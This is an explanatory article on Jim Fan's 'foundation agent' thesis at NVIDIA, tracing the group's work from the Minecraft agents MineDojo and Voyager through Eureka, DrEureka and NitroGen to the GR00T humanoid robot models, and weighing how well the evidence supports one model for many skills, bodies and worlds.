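# Jim Fan's "foundation agent" thesis: one model for many skills, bodies and worlds

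## What does Fan mean by a foundation agent?

A foundation agent is a proposed single AI model that can perform many skills, control many kinds of body, and act in many worlds, including video games, physics simulators and the physical world. Jim Fan, a research scientist at the chip company NVIDIA, coined the term to describe a goal rather than an existing system, and also made a claim about how to reach it. Fan and Yuke Zhu lead NVIDIA's Generalist Embodied Agent Research group (GEAR), which has worked on agents that play Minecraft, on simulated robot hands and, since 2024, mainly on GR00T, a series of models for humanoid robots.

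The name echoes "foundation model", the usual term for a large neural network, such as GPT-4, that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. GPT-4 produces text, whereas Fan described agents in NVIDIA's October 2023 podcast *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough* as models that take actions, see the consequences and improve themselves. An agent chooses its actions with a policy, a function from what it observes to what it does next. A game character's policy might take in the pixels on the screen and output a keypress, while a robot's might take in camera images and output motor commands. The embodiment is whatever body the policy controls, such as a game character or a robot arm. Fan uses "reality" for any world with its own rules in which an agent can act, including Minecraft and the physical world. A physics simulator provides many realities, since each setting of its gravity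 or friction makes a slightly different world.

### The talk and its three axes

Fan set out the idea in *The next grand challenge for AI*, a TED talk of just under ten minutes. He gave it at TEDAI in San Francisco, whose speaker page lists the talk. The event took place in October 2023, based on the date TED gives for another talk there, Legg and Anderson's *The transformative potential of AGI* (2023). The video was online by 23 January 2024, when *What is Nvidia's Foundation Agent?* (Spencer, 2024) linked to it, and TED released the audio on 9 February.

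Fan began with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but could only play Go. According to the summary in Geeky Gadgets' *NVIDIA Voyager AI Agent*, he then described progress toward general agents along three axes: the skills an agent has, the embodiments it can control and the realities it can master. AlphaGo is near the bottom of all three. Voyager, a Minecraft agent that writes its own programs for new tasks, is far along the skills axis, but it has one body in one game. MetaMorph, a project Fan developed with Stanford researchers, is far along the embodiments axis because one network controls thousands of simulated robots with different limbs. Fan's example for realities was Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's physics simulator. The foundation agent is far along all three axes.

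Voyager and MetaMorph are agents, while Isaac Sim is software for making worlds in which agents can act. Worlds, the axis Fan's argument depends on most, therefore had the least support in 2023.

The axes also have no units, and it is not obvious how to define them. In a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab and Jensen Huang’s Prediction*, Fan discussed the verb "open". Opening a door, a window, a bottle and a phone takes quite different motions, yet people easily apply the word to all of them, and he had seen no robot model that could do the same. It is unclear whether these count as one skill or four. The far corner of the map is therefore more a direction to move in than a point anyone could show they had reached.

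### More worlds in place of more text

The recipe comes from language models. ChatGPT writes poetry, translates and does arithmetic through one interface, text in and text out, and its makers trained it by scaling that up over enormous quantities of text. Fan wants an equally uniform interface for action. He described it in a talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference in March 2024, which covered much of the same ground as the TED talk: the model receives an "embodiment prompt" describing the body and an instruction describing the task, and it outputs actions. As a policy, that is

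action = π(observation, body, instruction)

An ordinary robot controller needs only the observation as input, because its body and task never change. If the body and task are also inputs, one set of network weights can in principle serve a drone, a humanoid and a game character. Developers would improve the model by training it in more realities, as they improved language models by training them on more text.

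At GTC, Fan argued for training an agent in more worlds, not just on more tasks in one good world, because the complexity of an environment limits the complexity of the agent that learns in it. An agent can learn only Go from a Go board, while Earth is open-ended enough for evolution to have produced every behavior of every living thing on it. He added that the agent needs knowledge from prior training, since exploring such a world from scratch is hopeless, and that it must be able to attempt any reasonable task a person can put into words.

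Simulation makes it easier to produce many realities for training. At GTC, Fan gave the example of a simulated character that went through ten years' worth of martial-arts practice in three days of computing. A physical robot yields at most 24 hours of data per day, and someone has to be paid to steer it. Fan told Sequoia Capital that simulated data grows with the number of graphics processors used. NVIDIA sells those processors, and Fan named computing power and simulation as the company's two advantages in robotics. His approach therefore suits NVIDIA unusually well, though that doesn't make it wrong.

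### The 10,001st reality

The boldest claim in Fan's thesis, which he wrote when the TED video came out, is that an agent that masters 10,000 diverse simulated realities "may well generalize to our physical world, which is simply the 10,001st reality".

The idea extends a standard technique called domain randomization. A policy that works in a simulator often fails on a real robot because the simulated friction, weights and lighting are slightly wrong. Engineers call the problem of overcoming this gap sim-to-real transfer. With domain randomization, they train the policy in thousands of copies of the simulator at once, each with slightly different physics, so that it can't depend on any one value of friction. They look for the policy π with the highest average score J(π, ξ), where ξ is a simulator setting drawn at random from a distribution p. The physical world corresponds to a setting ξ*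 that they never draw, and they are betting that it will behave like another draw from p.

Fan explained the 10,001st reality to Sequoia Capital in these terms, and he could point to DrEureka, a GEAR project in which a language model chose how to vary the simulator. The resulting policy kept a real robot dog balanced on a yoga ball with no further training. This is good evidence for domain randomization but much weaker evidence for the conjecture, because the worlds in that experiment all came from one simulator with different settings. Fan then extended the argument to virtual worlds of all kinds, including games, and concluded that the real world then "just becomes part of this bigger distribution". He kept an "if" but dropped the "may well" he had used in his post. Changing the friction and moving from Minecraft to a kitchen both count as changes of reality on his axis, but success with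 the first is little evidence of success with the second.

The conjecture holds only if the simulated worlds are varied enough, the physical world falls within their range, and one network can learn to act in all of them.

Running 10,000 simulations does not by itself guarantee variety. If every copy of a simulator has the same crude model of how cloth folds, the policy can learn to exploit the error in all of them, and adding another 10,000 copies won't help. Fan made a similar concession to Sequoia Capital, saying that the contents of simulation will not be as diverse as the situations robots meet in the real world.

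A varied set of simulated worlds can still fail to cover the physical one. Engineers can randomize only the effects that a simulator includes, such as friction. Fan himself said in the same interview that a gap in physics and visuals will always remain, however good the graphics. Games may differ from reality even more basically. Most blocks in Minecraft stay in midair when a player digs away what is under them, and it is hard to see how the range of variation across ten thousand worlds with rules like that would include the physical world.

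A policy that faces slightly different frictions can use cautious behavior that works tolerably in all of them. No such compromise exists between worlds with incompatible rules, so a foundation agent would have to recognize which world it is in and adapt. Fan argues that one model can do this by relying on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which he thinks robotics has not yet pushed to its limit. He hopes for a "scaling law for embodied AI", meaning a regular improvement with more data and larger models, but says that such laws are "yet to be studied".

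Fan also raised a timing problem. Deliberate planning might need about one decision per second, but fine motor control needs about a thousand, and he thought it "really hard" to encode both in a single model. Two models that pass messages to each other might work better, in which case the "one model" of the thesis would be a pair, but he called the question open. He had earlier leaned toward separate models when answering an audience question at GTC.

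GEAR's plans are perhaps the best guide to how much weight Fan put on the conjecture. The strategy he described to Sequoia Capital combines internet video, which is diverse but contains no motor commands, with simulation and recordings of people steering real robots. Those recordings would be unnecessary if simulated realities were enough. The conjecture therefore looks like a long-range hope that the group's plan did not depend on.

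### Why one model and not many

Fan's case for building one agent for everything, instead of several smaller ones that are each good at one job, comes from a keynote Zhu gave at CoRL, the Conference on Robot Learning. Zhu argued that AI fields tend to go through the same stages: researchers build specialists, a generalist overtakes them, and people then adapt the generalist to particular jobs. Fan says the resulting "specialized generalist" is often far more powerful than the original specialist. He gives the example of small models distilled from Llama, Meta's family of language models (trained to imitate it), which do better than the custom-built language systems of five years before.

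Fan told Sequoia Capital that before GPT-3 and ChatGPT, translation, coding, mathematics and creative writing each had their own models and training pipelines. A single model then handled all of these tasks, and engineers could prompt, fine-tune or distill it for whatever they needed. He said robotics in 2024 was still at the specialist stage, with specific hardware, data and methods for each task. He granted that specialists are easier in the short run, because a narrow set of tasks produces results sooner.

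Fan's account of what happened with language models is right, and it shows that a model can be broad without losing its edge on a narrow task, which was not obvious beforehand. But a model distilled from Llama also benefits from years of growth in data and computing, so we can't tell from the Llama comparison how much of its lead comes from generality itself.

Language had two other advantages. People had already written the training data and put it online, and every task came in the same format. Fan himself stresses that robotics lacks the data, since nobody can download a robot's motor signals from the internet. Robotics gets a common format only if something like the embodiment prompt works. When the interviewer Sonya Huang told him that some people in robotics think a general approach won't work at all, he replied with the history of language models. His case therefore rests mostly on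 the analogy with language, which is weakest on data and task format, where robots differ most from text.

The argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion. Zhu's sequence ends with many models descended from one, which is consistent with a warehouse robot and a game character running separate networks with a common parent. Fan closed his GTC talk with a stronger claim, that agents of every kind, virtual or physical, are different prompts to the same foundation agent. The history of language models is better evidence for a common parent than for a single agent.

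### How the term has moved

Fan was discussing the idea before he called it a "foundation agent". In Imbue's *Jim Fan, NVIDIA*, an interview from March 2023, he talked about "foundation models for embodied agents". He had recently published MineDojo, a platform for training agents in Minecraft, but he wanted general principles of embodied intelligence and warned other researchers against tricks that work only in that game. By October he was using the shorter name and describing the three axes.

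The foundation agent became a research program when GEAR was founded in early 2024. "We are building the Foundation Agent", Fan wrote in the announcement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GEAR research group created to develop AI robots and NPCs*. He also predicted that every machine that moves would one day be autonomous. *AI future* (2024), The Register's report on one of his presentations, remarks that he made the same prediction without reflecting on what it might imply. He did tell Sequoia Capital that robots in daily life would require safe hardware, privacy and regulation, and that these would take longer than the research. In an earlier comment reproduced by Upcarta, he agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the development of foundation models.

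The group's own agenda never quite matched the announcement. The version that UW ECE (2024), an advising blog at the University of Washington, carried on 26 February lists "foundation agents in virtual worlds" separately from general-purpose robots. NVIDIA's *GEAR* page also lists them separately, and describes its foundation agents as "large action models" that explore games and simulations. In this narrower sense, a foundation agent can stay entirely in software and doesn't have to generalize to the physical world, Fan's 10,001st reality. Press coverage also used the term more loosely, but in a different way. Geeky Gadgets called Voyager NVIDIA's own foundation agent, although it controls one body in one game.

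Fan himself used the term in its wide sense. He told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that the GEAR team's ultimate vision was a single model for many skills, many bodies and many worlds, "virtual or real". His 2026 speaker biography, RAISE Summit's *Jim Fan*, gives the group's mission as "generally capable physical AI", with no mention of virtual worlds.

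## How do the Minecraft agents lead to humanoid robots?

Fan's group mostly carried methods over from its Minecraft agents to its robot work. The two that recur are using knowledge that people have already put on the internet and having a language model write, run and correct code. The group did not build its robot models by enlarging a Minecraft agent, and none of the papers in this line of work reports running a game-trained network on a robot.

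### A reward signal from YouTube

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. A person usually writes the function that computes the reward. This is easy for "win at Go" but close to impossible for "build a haunted house with zombie inside", one of the tasks in *MineDojo* (2022), by Fan, Wang and colleagues. They tried to learn the reward from video instead.

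MineDojo combines about 3,100 Minecraft tasks, written in English, with a large collection of web data: more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos (33 years of footage), 6,735 wiki pages and 340,000 Reddit posts. Only the videos went into the experiments. Players who narrate their videos often describe what they are doing, so a clip and the words spoken over it make a rough pair of behavior and description. The team took 640,000 such pairs and trained a model, MineCLIP, to score how well a clip matches a piece of text. That score is the reward:

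reward = Φ(G, V)

where G is the instruction and V is the last 16 frames the agent saw. If the instruction is to shear a sheep, the score should rise as the screen comes to look more like clips in which players talk about shearing sheep. A new instruction then needs no new reward code.

Fan and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks. In eight of them, the game could confirm success, and the agents also received a bonus for succeeding. Overall, the agents did about as well as those trained on hand-written rewards, but results varied a lot by task. MineCLIP's agents succeeded in 84% of attempts at hunting a cow, compared with 48% for agents trained on the hand-written reward, but in 12% of attempts at shearing a sheep, compared with 52%.

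New instructions were harder. An agent trained on all 12 tasks succeeded in only 1.3% of its attempts to hunt a pig, an animal it had not dealt with before. After some further practice it succeeded 46% of the time, while an agent that started from scratch with the same amount of practice never succeeded.

One of the comparisons casts some doubt on the idea that skills will pass easily between worlds. When the team used OpenAI's original CLIP, a general image-and-text model, as the reward instead of MineCLIP, the agents failed every attempt at those eight tasks. Fan and colleagues suspect this happened because Minecraft's animals look too unlike real ones. The conjecture about the 10,001st reality depends on knowledge transferring in the other direction, from simulated worlds to the real one.

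### Voyager writes its own skills

MineDojo's agent took in pixels and an instruction and put out game controls, which is roughly what a robot model does. Voyager, the group's best-known Minecraft agent, gave that up. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it around GPT-4, which they used frozen, meaning that they never changed its weights. All of Voyager's learning takes place in the text it gives GPT-4 and the programs it saves. The loop runs as follows:

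1. GPT-4 receives a text description of the character's inventory, surroundings and health, with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It proposes the next task, under the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible. This is the automatic curriculum.
2. The system searches its skill library for the five saved programs that best fit the task.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task, which can call those saved programs.
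4. The program runs in the game. Any error messages, and any notes about missing materials, go back to GPT-4.
5. A separate GPT-4 prompt, the critic, checks whether the character has done the task and suggests a correction if it hasn't. GPT-4 then rewrites the program, for up to four rounds in all.
6. If the critic is satisfied, the program joins the skill library. Otherwise the task goes on the failed list, and the curriculum can return to it later.

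Wang and colleagues show part of this loop for a stone shovel. The game log from GPT-4's program showed that the character needed two more sticks, and two more planks to make sticks. GPT-4 then added steps to check for sticks and planks, cut an acacia log if there were too few planks, and craft the missing items and then the shovel. Once the critic finds a shovel in the inventory, later programs can make one with a single call.

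The main comparison was with AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into subgoals and has GPT-4 work through them. The table gives the average number of GPT-4 prompting rounds each system needed to reach each level of tools, up to a limit of 160 rounds.

| System | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run in three) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
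| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

Voyager also found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other systems, and traveled 2.3 times as far. Two more language-model agents, ReAct and Reflexion, never made even a wooden tool. But all three rival systems were built for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft. They left out agents that play from the screen because Voyager's much more powerful commands would have made the comparison unfair.

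Those commands limit what we can learn about robots from Voyager. It acts through Mineflayer, a programming interface in which one line of code can make the character go to a named monster and fight it. GPT-4 never sees an image, and the curriculum prompt excludes building and planting tasks because confirming them would require seeing the screen. A later project, *VoyagerVision* (2025), investigated adding visual information. Voyager is good evidence that an agent can set its own goals and build on what it has learned, but it is no evidence about control from pixels or control of a body. A robot has no ready-made command for picking up a cup, and most of the difficulty is in creating one.

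GPT-4 also supplied a lot of knowledge. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did. Wang and colleagues also put the character in a fresh world with an empty inventory and set it four new tasks, three times each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its skill library and in 11 without it, so on those tasks the library mostly reduced the number of rounds it needed.

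### From writing skills to writing rewards

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) kept Voyager's cycle of writing, running and revising code, but had GPT-4 write reward functions instead of code that controls the agent directly. Reinforcement learning uses each function to train a separate neural network, which moves a simulated robot. This avoids the problem of the missing commands, since GPT-4 only has to write code that scores a finger's movement, not code that produces it.

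GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, then writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one. It then gives GPT-4 the best function and a text summary of how each of its parts changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions. The cycle runs five times. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target angle. GPT-4 first based the reward on how close the object was to that angle and on the distance between the fingertips and the object. Later it rewrote the distance term and added a penalty for letting the object spin too fast.

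Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's reward functions with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Across 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot, they report that Eureka did better on 83% of tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. (The 83% appears to include ties, since the detailed results have Eureka matching or beating the human rewards on 24 of the 29.) Eureka also trained a five-fingered hand to spin a pen, though only in simulation. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random angles, then to follow a spinning pattern.

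Eureka is general in a different sense from a foundation agent. It designs the training for many robots, but produces a specialist policy for each task. A person also still has to supply the measure of success it uses to rank the rewards.

### Getting the result onto a real robot

When researchers put a walking policy from plain Eureka on a real robot dog, it didn't walk at all. A policy can score well in simulation by straining the motors or moving in ways that real hardware can't. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) changed the method to deal with this.

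DrEureka first told GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward, such as terms for smooth and stable motion. It then tested the resulting policy in simulation while varying one physical property at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which the policy still worked. GPT-4 used those ranges to choose which properties to randomize and by how much. It gave gravity a narrow range to represent slight slopes, and kept bounciness low because the task involved no bouncing. DrEureka then trained new policies under this domain randomization.

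The next table gives average speeds on a five-meter track in the lab, where the target was 2 meters per second.

| How the policy was trained | Speed of the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Plain Eureka: no safety terms, no randomization | 0.00 |
| Safety terms, no randomization | 1.21 |
| Safety terms, randomization over the full workable ranges | 1.43 |
| Safety terms, GPT-4 choosing within those ranges (average of 16 policies) | 1.66 |
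| The best of those 16 policies | 1.83 |
| Reward and randomization designed by people | 1.32 |

The researchers report that the robot moved 34% faster and 20% farther across several surfaces than it did with the human design. They could not tell in simulation which of the 16 policies would be best, so they had to try them all on the robot. On a robot hand that turns a cube, the best policy rotated the cube almost three times as much as the human design did, but the average policy dropped it sooner.

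The reward seems to have mattered more than the randomization. With safety terms in the reward and no randomization, the robot already walked at 1.21 meters per second, and GPT-4's randomization raised that by a little over a third on average. More variety wasn't always better, since randomizing over the full workable ranges did worse than letting GPT-4 choose within them. When GPT-4 had to choose without knowing the ranges, 15 of the 16 policies were dangerously jerky. If the same holds for whole worlds, the choice of realities an agent trains in will matter more than whether there are 10,000 of them.

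The yoga ball result is more encouraging for Fan's thesis. The simulator could not properly model a soft, bouncy ball, yet the policy kept a robot on a real one for an average of 15 seconds in the lab, where a person held the robot on a loose strap in case it fell. Outdoors, the robot stayed on for more than four minutes. Randomization can apparently make a policy robust to some effects that the simulator leaves out. However, DrEureka's policies used no cameras, so the experiments did not test whether they could handle the difference between simulated and real images.

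### The Physical Turing Test and learned worlds

By 2025 Fan was describing the goal in terms of household robots. In a talk that Sequoia Capital posted on 7 May 2025, he proposed a Physical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. In his scenario, as recounted in Walturn's *The Quiet Revolution*, you come home after a late-night hackathon to a clean house and a cooked dinner, and can't tell whether a person or a machine did the work. At the Machina event in 2026, he summarized the test as "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task," according to Humanoid Guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026).

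The test is much narrower than the foundation agent. A single type of humanoid that was good at housework could pass Fan's version without controlling another body or playing a game. The test measures progress only in skills, and only in the physical world.

Most of the talk was about where the training data would come from. According to Glasp's summary, *The Physical Turing Test* (2025), Fan described a progression from "digital twins" to "digital cousins" and then "digital nomads". A digital twin is an exact copy of a robot and its surroundings, which engineers build in a conventional simulator and then randomize. A digital cousin only resembles a real place, and generative models supply much of its content, so developers can make many more of them. The last step, digital nomads, uses a video model as the simulator. Because the model was trained on enormous amounts of internet video, it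 can generate footage of situations that nobody has built by hand.

Fan's case for simulating with video models is mainly about variety. Someone has to build a conventional simulator piece by piece, whereas a video model gets its variety from what people have filmed. It can also learn effects that nobody programmed. Humanoid Guide reports that at Machina, Fan gave buoyancy, reflection and collision as examples for NVIDIA's Cosmos models. He has not abandoned conventional simulation, and at the same event he described scanning real places with an iPhone and simulating them in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab.

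Learned worlds would change the 10,001st-reality argument, because a model trained on footage of the real world mostly produces variations on it, not worlds with other rules. The physical world is then much more likely to fall within the range of training, but this is less surprising, and the agent learns less about adapting to unfamiliar rules. A new risk is that a policy may learn to rely on physically impossible events that a video model has made look convincing.

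In Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks*, Fan calls his approach "data maximalist, model minimalist." He wants the policy to take in pixels and output actions, regardless of whether its training data came from teleoperation (people steering robots), simulation or a learned world. On that view, games are another source of data.

### NitroGen takes a robot design back to games

The group returned to games with *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), this time using a network that plays from the screen. They trained a version of the architecture behind GR00T N1, NVIDIA's first open humanoid model, on video games. Fan and Zhu were among the project's advisers.

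Ordinary gameplay videos, like other internet video, don't include the commands behind the action. But some players show a picture of a gamepad in the corner of their videos, with buttons that light up as they press them. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a model to read the inputs from the picture. In tests, it identified buttons correctly in 96% of frames but was less exact on joystick positions. After discarding stretches in which the players did little, the team had 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They masked the gamepad picture when training NitroGen so that it couldn't read the inputs directly.

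The finished model takes one frame as input and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions. Without further training on any particular game, it completed a meaningful share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games. Some of these games have randomly generated levels, which the model could not have memorized.

For each of two games, the researchers tested transfer by leaving the game out of the training data, then fine-tuning the model on it and comparing the result with an identical network trained on that game from scratch. Pretraining raised the rate of completed tasks by an average of 10% in a top-down roguelike and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 25% gain would take a network from completing 40% of its tasks to 50%.

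With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. NitroGen had learned skills that many games share. Magne and colleagues think the role-playing game benefited more because the training data contained more games like it, which again suggests that a new world has to resemble the ones the model trained on.

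These results are encouraging, but they are a long way from an agent that enters a new world and copes. All the gains on unseen games came after fine-tuning. The test software also froze each game while NitroGen worked out its next move, and a robot can't pause the world. And because the team removed the parts of GR00T that take in language and the state of the robot's body, NitroGen's policy is just

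action = π(observation)

which lacks two of the three inputs in Fan's formula for a foundation agent. It can't follow an instruction, and its only "body" is a gamepad.

Magne and colleagues took a network design that NVIDIA had developed for humanoid robots and found that it also works for playing games with a gamepad. This supports Fan's view that one kind of model can suit both robots and games. But the team reports no test on a physical robot, which leaves open whether anything learned in a game helps a robot.

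### Which parts of the conjecture have been tested

NitroGen directly supports one premise of the 10,001st-reality conjecture, that a single network can act in many worlds, at least when those worlds are games that share a controller. Its results on held-out games also show that varied training helps with a new virtual world, and helps more when that world resembles the training data. DrEureka tests whether the physical world falls within the range of the simulated ones, but only for specialist policies trained in variations of one simulator. MineDojo and Voyager provide little evidence either way, since each agent stayed inside Minecraft.

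None of these projects trains one network in many different worlds and then tests it in the physical one. Researchers could adapt NitroGen's method to do this by pretraining a network on games, fine-tuning it on a small amount of robot data, and comparing it with an identical network trained on the robot data alone. If the game-trained network did no better, training on a variety of games would be a poor substitute for experience of the physical world.

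## How far can one model control many bodies?

NitroGen could learn from more than a thousand games partly because they all accept the same gamepad. Robots have no common controller. In NVIDIA's simulated tests of GR00T N1, for example, a single Panda arm took commands for moving and rotating its gripper, and the model received images from three cameras. The GR-1 humanoid took joint positions for its arms, hands, waist and neck, and had one camera in its head. The numbers recorded from one robot therefore mean something different from those recorded from the other.

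NVIDIA's paper *GR00T N1* (2025) describes robot data as an archipelago of "data islands". Any one humanoid produces far too little data to train a general model, and recordings from many robots don't automatically add up to one large dataset.

Agrim Gupta, Fan and colleagues had worked on a simulated version of this problem in MetaMorph (2022). They described each body as a sequence of parts, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. A transformer received numbers describing each limb's shape and current motion, and it output commands for the joints. A robot with more limbs had a longer sequence. The network could control some bodies it had never trained on, but all the bodies came from one construction kit in one simulator, so they had the same kinds of joints and sensors.

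### What the bodies share in GR00T N1

NVIDIA released GR00T N1 in March 2025. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which means it takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The slower of its two modules is a vision-language model that interprets the camera images and the instruction about ten times a second. The faster one combines that output with the robot's state, such as its joint positions, and produces 120 motor commands a second.

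This is a compromise between the single model and the pair of models that Fan considered in 2024. NVIDIA trained the two modules together, but left the language part of the slower module unchanged.

The fast module generates actions by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a sequence of 16 actions in a few steps. The random start is useful because people often do a task in more than one way. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will knock the cup over. With a random start, the model can choose one side.

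In training, the system takes a demonstrated sequence of actions, A, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is all noise, and at 1 it is the demonstrated actions. The fast module, V, receives the mixture and has to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the actions. Training minimizes the average squared error:

L(θ) = E ‖V_θ(φ, A_τ, q) − (A − ε)‖²

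The symbol θ stands for the module's weights, φ for the output of the vision-language module and q for the robot's state. E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ. The paper prints the target with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit its procedure for generating actions. To act, the model draws fresh noise and updates it K times, adding V/K each time. NVIDIA used K = 4, so with perfect predictions each update would cover a quarter of the distance from the noise to a good sequence of actions.

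All bodies share the vision-language module and the main network of the fast module. Each kind of body has its own small encoders, which convert its state and actions into a common format, and its own decoder, which converts the main network's output into commands for that body.

These encoders and decoders serve the purpose of Fan's "embodiment prompt", but less generally. A prompt could describe a robot the model had never encountered, whereas GR00T N1 has no trained encoders or decoder for a new robot, so someone has to collect data from that robot before the model can control it properly. MetaMorph was closer to Fan's formula in this respect, because it took a description of the body as an input.

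### The data pyramid

NVIDIA organized the training data as a pyramid, with web data and videos of people at the base, synthetic data in the middle, and recordings from real robots at the top. The team had only 88 hours of its own teleoperation data, so it added public datasets from other robots.

The middle layer is synthetic data generated from a much smaller amount of recorded data. From a small set of human demonstrations, NVIDIA's software generated 780,000 simulated ones, equivalent to about 6,500 hours, in 11 hours. The team also fine-tuned video models on its 88 hours of teleoperation and used them to generate 827 hours of footage in which the robot followed new instructions.

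To use the human videos, the team had to create action labels for them. It trained one network to compress the change between two frames into a short code, and another to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code therefore had to capture what had moved. Clips of people and several different robots moving the right arm to the left had similar codes. GR00T N1 learned to predict these codes as if they were commands for another body.

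The GR00T N1 paper reports that the model outperformed two established imitation-learning methods in simulated tests on several kinds of robot. The team fine-tuned the model before these tests, so the results are better evidence for a common starting point than for one finished network that runs every robot. The other two methods also used different network designs, so it is hard to tell how much of GR00T N1's advantage came from pooling data across bodies.

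### People as the main source of data

By 2026 Fan was saying that teleoperation was past its best. According to Humanoid Guide, he said at Machina that a robot in practice produces only about three hours of data a day. He proposed using first-person video of people at work instead. EgoScale, a GEAR project, pretrained a model on 20,000 hours of such video and no robot data. Another 50 hours of glove recordings and four hours of teleoperation were enough for the model to sort cards and handle syringes.

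In its announcement of GR00T N1.7, a later model in the series, NVIDIA reports that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video more than doubled average task completion. The company calls this the first scaling law for robot dexterity. Fan had hoped for such a law in 2024, so this is progress on his program, although it took twenty times as much data to slightly more than double performance.

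GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented at CoRL in November 2026, took this approach much further. It is a world action model (WAM), which predicts future video and robot actions together. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, gives the example of a robot pushing a part into a slot, where the model predicts both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot.

This makes human video easier to use. A video without action labels still has later frames that the model can learn to predict. When the model then trains on robot data, it has already learned something about how objects respond to being pushed or picked up. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that world action models adapt to new bodies with fewer demonstrations than VLAs need.

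Antipov (2026), in *Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает*, lists the training data as 402,730 hours of first-person human video, 10,184 hours of people demonstrating tasks with handheld grippers, and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation. Human video makes up about 92% of the total. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of human video, which Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, counts as part of the training data.

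NVIDIA tested the value of the human video by increasing the amount used in training. The model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%, according to 易. This is some of the best evidence that a model can apply what it learns from one body to another, since a person's arms and hands are unlike a robot's. However, progress is a weaker measure than success, because a robot can complete most of a task and still fail.

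Teleoperation is still necessary with GR00T 2. At Fan's figure of three hours a day, one robot would need more than 21 years to record the 23,500 hours in the training mix.

None of the three categories is games or simulation. NVIDIA built GR00T 2 on its Cosmos video models, and it describes the videos used for Cosmos 3 as real-world footage too. GR00T N1 had used thousands of hours of simulated demonstrations, so on this breakdown GEAR expanded its range of bodies while relying more on data from one world, the physical one. Simulation is still used after pretraining. Docca describes how the company MicroAGI trained GR00T 2 further in simulation so that a robot arm could swap Ethernet cables.

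### Learning a task from another body

NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks the robot had not performed before. It separately tested whether robots could learn from demonstrations by people or other devices, an ability it calls X-Adapt. The table combines results that 易 and Antipov report.

| Task | Demonstrations of that task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 new tasks | None | 40% on average |
| The same 50 tasks | One per task, on the robot | 71% on average |
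| The same 50 tasks | Five per task, on the robot | 95% on average |
| Placing filter paper in a funnel and wetting it | By people only | 65% |
| Assembling a toy truck with a YAM robot arm | With a handheld gripper only | 60% |

Docca also reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations of them. This measure sets a much lower bar than the average success rate, which was 40%. A robot that succeeds at a task one time in five has an 89% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. If both figures come from the same trials, the model never completed ten of the tasks and averaged 50% on the other 40.

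The improvement from a few demonstrations is impressive. Recording five took less than three minutes, and fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. The tasks were short, though, with demonstrations averaging about half a minute each.

The X-Adapt results bear more directly on the question of many bodies. The robot that handled the filter paper had no teleoperated examples of that task and still succeeded about two times in three, so knowledge of a task can come from another body. But 易 notes that the model still needs some general motion data from the target robot to adapt to its hardware. These tests did not include a robot for which GR00T 2 had no data at all, which the full version of Fan's embodiment prompt would require.

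The range of bodies is wider than in most robot research. GR00T 2 controlled robot arms with grippers and also five-fingered Sharpa hands, which have 22 degrees of freedom each. NVIDIA made a smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, for humanoids. Antipov reports that a Unitree G1 humanoid running Turbo handed out popcorn in all 48 trials and cleared assorted objects from a table with 93% success. Turbo takes 124 milliseconds to make a prediction on the robot's own computer, and a separate, faster controller then moves the body.

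GR00T 2 is closer to a family of models than to one agent, because a fine-tuned arm and a humanoid running Turbo use different weights. This is what one would expect from Zhu's account of specialized generalists. All the figures come from NVIDIA, which did not plan to release the model's weights and code until December.

### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks that training on human video leaves out the most important information. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that people handle objects largely by touch, citing the human hand's roughly 17,000 touch receptors and an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. A video shows where someone's fingers went, but not how hard they pressed. Brooks also argued that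 AI had succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare those signals, and that they have no comparable tradition for touch.

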